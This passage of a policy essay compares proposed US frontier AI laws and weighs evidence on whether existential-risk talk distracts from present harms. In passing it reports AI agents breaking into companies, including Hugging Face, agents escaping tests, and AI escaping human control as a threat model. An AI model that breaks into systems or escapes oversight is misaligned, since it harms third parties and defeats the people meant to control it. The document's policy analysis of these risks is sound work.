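No statute backs the commitments that leading AI companies made around September. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups credited the companies with progress on agreements to give outsiders more visibility into frontier development, but objected that such agreements cover only what the companies allow. A company could drop out at any time, although the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception.

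Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. No federal statute requires these audits. The force's leverage probably comes from other steps the government could take against a company that refused, such as restricting its exports or buying from its rivals.

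Hashim and colleagues think a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The informal system is faster than the bills would be, since the auditors are due within weeks and Congress would need many months to produce any. But a company that disagrees with the White House cannot cite a published standard or request a hearing.

### The FRONTIER Act

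The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary without a Senate vote. Within 180 days the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would then review them at least once a year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". Developers would still choose their own risk thresholds, so the Under Secretary could require a more thorough framework but probably couldn't decide how dangerous a model may be.

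Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a new model, and report any critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. Unlike California's law, the bill counts loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, if the research model was above the compute threshold. Anthropic could have argued that it never lost control of its models, because it had left their internet access open by mistake.

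Large developers would also have to publish a framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that they had. The very largest would need an independent verification organisation (IVO) as well, to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

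To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests it would use. It would then report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the response was adequate. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

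Developers would hire their own IVOs, subject to rules on conflicts of interest and funding. Large developers would also pay a registration fee, but it would cover only the cost of the register, so Congress would have to fund the rest of the regulator's work.

A company would not automatically have to follow an IVO's recommendations. The July text penalises a company that hires no IVO, denies it access or misses a report, but not one that considers the recommendations and rejects them. However, the Under Secretary could write regulations that require corrective action in some circumstances.

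Only the Commerce Secretary could halt a model. An emergency order could stop its development, internal use or release, and would take effect as soon as the company received it. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that.
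2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but also makes the final decision.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the company waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, five days remain to replace it with a final order.
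4. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but only with new findings based on the facts at the time.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose more than six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. The judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience could lead to up to 10 years in prison.

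The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. On a plain reading, the Secretary would therefore only have to show that the risk exists now, not that an attack is about to happen.

The July bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have ruled out the treatment of Fable 5 if officials were acting on such a risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, could probably still use export controls.

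Obernolte said in the bill's defense that it focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that not every AI developer should face the same regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate care more about who sets the safety standards, and they want the government to write binding ones because they think companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust.

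Representative Lori Trahan, another of the original sponsors, has since revised the bill. Unlike the July text, her version wouldn't override stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models. But Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards, so it doesn't meet the groups' main demand.

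### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a full discussion draft on 2 December, which Targeted News Service carried. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that AI companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies. Under the act, the government would write the rules and do the testing.

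Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills. It is also the only one that clearly has public officials examine a model before a company's own staff start relying on it. Judging by the incidents of 2026, officials would be most useful at that stage.

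The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at power plants, and it limits how long each can stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An AI regulator could copy this rule, but with only about five frontier developers, it would soon run out of places to move its inspectors. Hiring inspectors would be even harder, given CAISI's existing staffing problems.

SAFE would also let CAISI control the pace of development by requiring a company to set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, which makes SAFE the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

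A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities. Officials can count the chips a company uses for research or the AI agents it runs without supervision. Capabilities are harder to measure, and a company might discover only after training a model that it had exceeded the limit.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final text makes this liability strict, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI under it without proving that OpenAI was careless. The provision fits the agent incidents well, because the victims had no contract with the developer. It would probably do little about a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon, since the model would be doing what its user asked.

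Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is a licensing law that would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on IVOs for the assessments. Schiff had argued for part of this approach in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law requiring them at every company. His main reason was that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and had failed.

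Licensing based on private assessments divides responsibility. The regulator takes the blame if an approved model does harm, but the IVO has seen the evidence. A regulator without its own testers would find it hard to overrule an IVO's approval or rejection, and might approve whatever the IVO approved. SAFE avoids this problem but needs far more government staff.

### The companies' designs and the simpler bills

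Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The draft would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

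Under this draft, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Officials would have to prove this to a court, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". The evaluators would not need a licence.

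Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second claim is plausible because officials can currently use export controls without going to court first. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had promoted openly since June. But promoting the general policy openly doesn't answer the criticism of the threshold for blocking a model. The company did promise to rewrite the wording that would override state laws.

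OpenAI's blueprint includes advisory tests by CAISI, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate" for companies that sell to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that there are no agreed tests, and that the blueprint lists duties as if they were separate when they have to be carried out in order. For instance, auditors need a standard before they can audit, and the standard needs reliable measurements. The same criticism applies to the bills in Congress, though SAFE and FRONTIER at least give officials time to write the rules first.

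Some people prefer a private regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. Frontier developers would have to join, and the body could change its tests without waiting for Congress. The federal agency above it would need enough expertise to recognise weak rules, since the developers would have a large say in writing them. The agency would also need its own quick way to halt a model, because a body that depends on five companies' fees might hesitate to close down one of them.

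In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a tougher bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would put the testing in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The tests, some of them classified, would include attempts to make a model misbehave, according to a blog post by the company ObjectSecurity. Companies could not release a covered model without meeting their obligations to the programme, and any that did would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. They would have to take part in the programme but wouldn't necessarily have to achieve a particular result.

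Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, this programme would be temporary. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent form of federal oversight to Congress. According to the bill text on congress.wiki, the programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. Gathering evidence before choosing a regulator is sensible, but Congress would then need to pass a second law, and the evidence might be out of date by then.

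Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the House bill, which followed OpenAI's disclosure in July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Stanciuc (2026) describes a separate Senate version from September in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. A shutdown power is useful only if officials know when to use it, so it would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which even OpenAI's leaders did not see coming.

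Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. Such a duty adapts to new dangers without new legislation, but a company may not learn what counts as reasonable until a court decides.

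| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests | Permission before release | Who can halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House system | Nobody has published one | Agencies, by agreement, and auditors the company hires | In practice, sometimes | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developer, within federal minimum requirements | IVO that the developer hires | No | Commerce Secretary, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
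| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal standard | IVO | No | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government staff inside the company | Tests and standards come first | Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | IVO | Yes | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| Anthropic's draft | Mostly the developer | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | No | Government, after proving imminent risk to a court |
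| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI recommends safeguards | CAISI | A test, but not approval | CAISI can't |
| FINRA-style body | Industry body, under a federal agency | The body's own staff | Depends on its rules | The body or the agency above it |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | Must take part in testing | The penalty deters release without testing |
| House "kill switch" bill | None | Nobody in particular | No | Federal government |

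### One model under each design

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years, the company has earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI. Half of the experts who tested the model think it would help a novice make a dangerous virus, while the other half think the novice would still fail in the laboratory.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, this is a frontier model, and the company counts as "very large" because its revenue is above $5 billion and its spending is above $10 billion. It therefore needs an IVO. The other proposals are aimed at the same kind of company, so this section assumes they cover it too.

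The IVO has to weigh the model's benefits against its risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits are worth $20 billion and a successful attack would do $2 trillion in damage. If the model adds a 0.1% chance of such an attack, the expected harm is $2 billion and the model passes easily. If it adds 5%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. The two groups of experts could both accept this formula and reach opposite answers, because the result depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

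The bill gives the IVO a reason to side with the worried half. The IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. A careful IVO would therefore put its doubts in writing. The company would have to reply within two weeks, but it might already have released the model, because the bill doesn't require an assessment before each release.

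To stop the model, the Commerce Secretary would have to issue an emergency order. The sceptical experts could say that the model only repeats what is in textbooks, and the bill excludes information available elsewhere. But another AI model of this kind doesn't count as a source, so the company could not defend itself by showing that a rival's model gave the same help. If the Secretary sided with the worried experts and explained why, a court would probably uphold the order, since American judges usually let an agency choose between qualified experts who disagree.

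The bill also lets the Secretary restrict only part of the model's use, through orders that apply to particular people, purposes or missing safeguards. The company might, for example, go on selling the model to most customers but let only verified laboratories ask it detailed questions about viruses. A partial restriction seems the best response when experts disagree, because it reduces the danger without keeping the model from everyone else.

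Under SAFE, the disagreement would arise earlier, among government evaluators, before the company's own staff could use the model. The result would depend on how officials had written the standard. If the company had to show that a novice would fail, the model would probably not pass, but if evaluators had to show that a novice would succeed, it probably would. The Secretary could block the release either way.

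Under MONITOR, the company could not release the model until it had approval, so an undecided regulator would keep it off the market. This would protect the public if the worried experts are right. If they are wrong, the company would lose sales and its customers would miss out on the model's benefits. The delay might last as long as the experts disagreed.

OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite default. If CAISI's experts could not agree by the deadline, the company could release the model. Anthropic's draft would probably allow the release too, because the government would have to convince a court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and the company could call half of the experts as witnesses.

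Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company would have to submit the model to the Department of Energy for testing, and could release it after meeting its obligations. The company's revenue is about $5.5 million a day, and the minimum fine for skipping the tests would take about 18% of that. A company that expected to grow quickly might still pay the fine to get ahead of a rival, unless the government sought a larger one. A "kill switch" law would not delay the release, and officials would have to decide afterwards whether disputed evidence justified a shutdown. Under today's informal system, the company would have to find out what the White House wanted.

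Small changes to the example can matter as much as the choice of bill. If the company had earned $4.9 billion instead of $6 billion, the July FRONTIER Act would not require an IVO, even though the model would be just as dangerous. A yearly auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework, so the Under Secretary might never receive a verdict on the experts' disagreement.

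### Models with public weights

If the company published the model's weights, every design that relies on stopping a model later would largely fail. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an emergency order also covers modified copies and later models trained on the original's output. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

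MONITOR's approval and SAFE's tests come early enough to prevent this. But they could also stop companies from publishing useful models. A company that publishes weights can't check or monitor its users, so under a licence it would have to show that the model was safe no matter who used it. Because the biological tests are so unclear, perhaps few frontier models would qualify. Researchers and small firms that build on open models would then depend more on the few companies that sell access.

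Even FRONTIER could affect people who only adapt an open model. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computation used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. A university that fine-tuned an open model already above the threshold might therefore count as having trained a frontier model. It would then have to publish reports and disclose incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Obernolte and Franklin reply that the bill focuses on the largest developers, which is true of the audits and the IVOs but not of these basic duties. Congress could fix this by counting only the computation that a developer adds.

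### Who checks the auditors?

Five of the designs rely on private assessors, so Bullock's worry that auditors in Illinois will compete to be lenient applies to them too. ARI and its co-signatories want audits to be compulsory and independent. Anthropic's draft only partly meets those demands, since any evaluator could register.

The July FRONTIER Act has better protection. The Under Secretary would license IVOs, could check an IVO's findings with another assessment, and would have to revoke the licence of any IVO that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent and numerous enough. The text doesn't stop a company from switching to a more lenient IVO, although the Under Secretary could probably add a rule against it.

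Licensed IVOs would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. The argument for immunity is that no small organisation could insure itself against a disaster costing billions, so there might be no IVOs without it. But immunity would remove the threat of damages, leaving the risk of losing its licence as an IVO's only incentive to be careful. Congress could limit the immunity to IVOs that had met a reasonable standard of care.

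Maloy describes SAFE's testers as "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Government staff have an advantage over private assessors because they have no client to lose. But the president can fire their superiors, so they may be less independent of the White House than of the companies.

### When the powers would start

Most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after passage, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers before then. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but without the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence.

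The July FRONTIER Act is no faster. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs. Companies would then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first one with room for a client is licensed. Even if that licence came on the same day as the rules, the two periods would add up to about 18 months. If no IVO qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin. The bill's emergency powers have no such delay.

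Some delay is hard to avoid, because agencies must publish proposed rules and consider comments, and there are not yet enough government testers for SAFE or IVOs for FRONTIER. Beyer says Congress must act quickly but also get the law right, and his office was still asking experts to comment on the text in November. Duties that need no new testers could start much earlier. A company can report an incident or show officials its records as soon as the government has someone to receive them. Congress could also require companies to give the government the reports of the auditors they hire by 31 December, though nobody would yet have checked whether those auditors were independent.

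## Does concern with long-term risk draw attention from present harms?

The main AI bills in Congress are mostly about catastrophic risk, and they would probably do little for a family that blames a chatbot for a death. Some critics have argued for years that talk of future catastrophe takes attention, money and legislative time away from people AI is already harming, and that this suits the companies.

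The best-known version of this argument dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, replied three days later that the letter ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" had steered the debate towards imaginary digital minds (quoted in PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

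They also thought that describing AI as a mind with its own aims shifts blame away from the people who build it. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, make clear which media are synthetic, and answer for what their products generate. So they would give regulators power over many of the same companies, but for different purposes.

Others have since made the same charge. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive", as the philosopher Huw Price notes in *Big bang, low bar*. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accuse corporate labs of publishing research that will "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard,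 2026) adds data centres and military AI to the neglected harms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take risks on every time scale seriously but think that extreme claims about superintelligence weaken AI governance.

A company can benefit from talking about a real danger, so the companies' motives don't show whether the danger is real. The critics can point out that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most injuries from chatbots. But if executives hoped that warnings of extinction would protect them from regulation, the strategy was risky. Congress is now considering bills that would let the government block companies' models or slow their research.

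The rest of the charge is that people worry less about present harms when they hear about extinction, that journalists and funders neglect those harms, and that legislators do less about them. Any of these three claims could be true without the others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential risk. But that attention might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction, which only an experiment can test directly.

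### Do warnings of extinction change what people worry about?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people who each took part only once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

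Each participant in the three treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

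Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main measures were AI's capability to cause each outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The first study measured only capability. The researchers then realised that their capability question might mix likelihood with impact, so the second study measured those two instead. The third study measured all three.

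The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. The P value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false, about three would still pass that test by luck, so the table gives P values adjusted for the number of tests.

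| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
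| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. In the first study they also made people think it was more capable of immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted from present harms. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened.

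One result does fit the distraction charge. In the second study, people who read about extinction expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study found no such fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is possible. The difference between the studies could be due to chance, the British participants, or the questions, since people in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind and people in the third rated all of them.

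Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news, and all three studies were done before AI agents broke into real companies. Hoes's summary is more careful than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Campaigners have found that warnings of extinction don't hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

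### From readers to institutions

Participants in an experiment can rate every risk at ten without giving anything up, but a legislative committee has limited time and can't spend the same morning on both superintelligence and wrongful arrests. Legislators also get much of their information from officials, experts and companies, and a few staff members may write most of a bill. Legislators could therefore neglect a harm that the public still cares about.

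*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against the claim that long-term risk distracts individuals from present harms, but considers the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention unresolved. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

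Institutions sometimes make this choice openly. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An institute with limited staff can't work on everything, and this one left out harms that many of the critics care about most. The announcement doesn't show that anyone else in government stopped working on those harms.

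### News coverage and research money

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third covered legal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks. If all of those had been about present harms instead, the number of articles on present harms would have risen by at most 8%.

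Environmental harm is an exception that supports critics such as Lennard. It appeared in 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk, though lasting coverage of data centres may have changed this since 2024. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries over the same period, found that the risks of people's interactions with AI, including unsafe reliance on it, were also neglected, appearing in only 9.3% of its articles. The first lawsuit over a teenager's death after conversations with Character.AI came in the last month of the sample.

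These percentages are approximate. Both studies used an AI model to sort the articles, and Allaham and colleagues found that it put about 15% of the examples they checked in a clearly wrong category. The samples also leave out some major newspapers because many articles were behind paywalls. Finally, counting articles gives a front-page warning from a famous scientist the same weight as a short report on an inside page.

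There is less evidence about research money. In an early reply to the charge, the Future of Life Institute (2018) denied that the two fields were competing for a fixed pie of funding and described "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". It also thought the fields attracted different people, since someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms than superintelligence. Separate funding was plausible for private donors with different interests. But the institute funds work on long-term risk, and it wrote before governments had AI institutes with budgets to divide.

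### What legislators discuss and pass

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied reports from the 18 American states whose official AI committees had published one. They compared the risks in these reports with those in a collection of research papers. The papers were chosen because they classify AI risks, so the collection probably gives more space to unusual risks than research in general does.

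| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| AI performing worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

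None of the 18 committees mentioned an AI pursuing its own goals, so fear of this can't have displaced other concerns from their reports. The committees did neglect some of the critics' concerns, but enthusiasm for AI seems a likelier reason than fear of extinction. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports gave more space to AI's benefits than to its risks. Eleven of the committees gave economic growth as a motive, and 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee came from industry.

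Committee reports do not reliably predict what legislatures later do. California and Illinois are among the 18, and both later passed laws on catastrophic risk. But such laws are rare. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 new state AI laws that year. Of these, 28 placed specific duties on private developers or on companies that use AI, and two were frontier safety laws, California's and New York's. By 1 July 2026, states had passed another 109 AI laws and 28 on data centres, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

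The number of laws doesn't measure how much time each one took, and a frontier law that the industry opposes may take far more than a short ban on deepfakes. Counts can also miss much of the protection against present harms. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) relies on a collection of more than 1,000 AI documents that typically leaves out general laws, so the product-liability and consumer statutes behind the chatbot lawsuits would not appear in it.

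California is a more direct test, because its legislature dealt with both subjects in one session. In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Congress has passed the Take It Down Act, against intimate deepfakes, but none of its three main bills on frontier AI. So there is little sign that concern about catastrophe has stopped legislators from acting on present harms. It is more convincing to complain that when legislators write rules specifically for frontier developers, they mostly cover only catastrophes and leave the same companies' everyday harms to other laws.

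### Are "near-term" and "long-term" the right categories?

Several philosophers and policy researchers think the two sides disagree less than it seems. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels mix up four questions: whether a problem involves current or future AI capabilities, whether its effects come soon or much later, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. In cases from 2026, the answers often don't go together, though people commonly assume that a "long-term" risk is distant, speculative and enormous.

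| Case | Capabilities | Timing of effects | Evidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images | Current | Now | Strong | Millions of images |
| AI agents hacking companies | Current | Now | Strong | Small so far |
| Lasting concentration of power | Current and future | Gradual, over years or decades | Mixed | Possibly extreme |
| AI escaping human control for good | Future | Within a few years, on some forecasts | Uncertain | Extreme |

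The hacking incidents belong to both cases for a regulator, since they harmed companies and were also a sign that worse failures could follow. For an AI that escapes human control, the disagreement is about the third question, how much evidence a government should need before it acts on an extreme danger, and better labels can't settle it.

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) separates the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. Whether a model could help an amateur make a virus is a question for biologists and testers, separate from the political question of whether OpenAI gains from talking about viruses. Much of the charge that long-term risk distracts from present harms is political, so it can be right about the companies without showing that the danger is small. Equally, proving that the danger is real doesn't show that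 governments are dividing their time well.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and questions whether present harms and long-term risk are separate. Most writers imagine a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system taking over in a single event. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller ethical and social harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, manipulation might weaken elections while surveillance and job losses weaken people's ability to resist, until a society can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

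If this is right, work on present harms also reduces existential risk. It would also be a reason to change the law. In California, 60 separate deaths linked to one chatbot over a year would not count as a catastrophe, because they would not be a single incident. A regulator that took accumulation seriously would add up the harm from each model over time. But nobody knows where the critical thresholds are or how close a society is to one. Almost any harm could contribute to an eventual collapse, so the theory is little help to a regulator deciding which to deal with first.

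### Policies that both cases support

The two sides can cooperate without first settling these questions. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. They think this approach works best when action is urgent and agreement on the underlying principles is far away. They also call it a stopgap, and warn that a careless version may produce only empty principles, such as a promise that developers will act responsibly.

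Mandatory incident reporting is probably the best candidate for agreement between the two sides, because each would learn something it wants to know. A single office could collect reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm, which would help the present-harms case, and of agents escaping from tests, which would help the long-term-risk case. But the two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, because under California's definition the state would receive few reports of either kind.

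Protecting whistleblowers also helps address both present harms and long-term risk, since an employee may know about a missing age check or a stolen model. Giving outside auditors access does too, provided the law lets them examine products as well as dangerous capabilities. Gebru and colleagues demand that developers answer for what their systems do, and part of the SAFE AI Act would similarly make developers liable for their models' unintended actions.

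### Where they still conflict

A regulator concerned with catastrophe can concentrate on about five companies, which it can identify by their computing power and spending. A regulator concerned with present harms would also have to cover the thousands of companies that make or use companion apps, image editors and facial-recognition software.

An agency with authority over all these companies would have to divide its budget. Suppose it had $100 million a year, the amount in the draft House bill for CAISI, and spent $15 million on testing and inspecting each of the five frontier developers. That would leave $25 million for every other company, or $5,000 each if there were 5,000 of them, which might pay for a few days of one inspector's time. The agency would therefore have to wait for complaints about most of them, as the FTC does. Congress could set aside separate money for each task so that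 an emergency at one frontier developer didn't consume the whole budget, but it would then have to decide in advance how much each task should get.

The two cases also support different amounts of openness. Gebru and colleagues want companies to publish how they build their models, so that outsiders can find stolen work and bias. People who fear catastrophe would keep some of the same information secret, because it could help a foreign rival or a terrorist. A regulator could often satisfy both groups by publishing data on injuries and showing technical details only to approved researchers.

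Compromise is harder over models with public weights. People worried about the concentration of power may want more of these models, so that universities and small companies don't depend on a few developers. But a regulator can't recall copies of a model once its weights are public, so people worried about biological weapons may want to block the release of the most capable ones.

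## How have the two cases competed in lawmaking since 2023?

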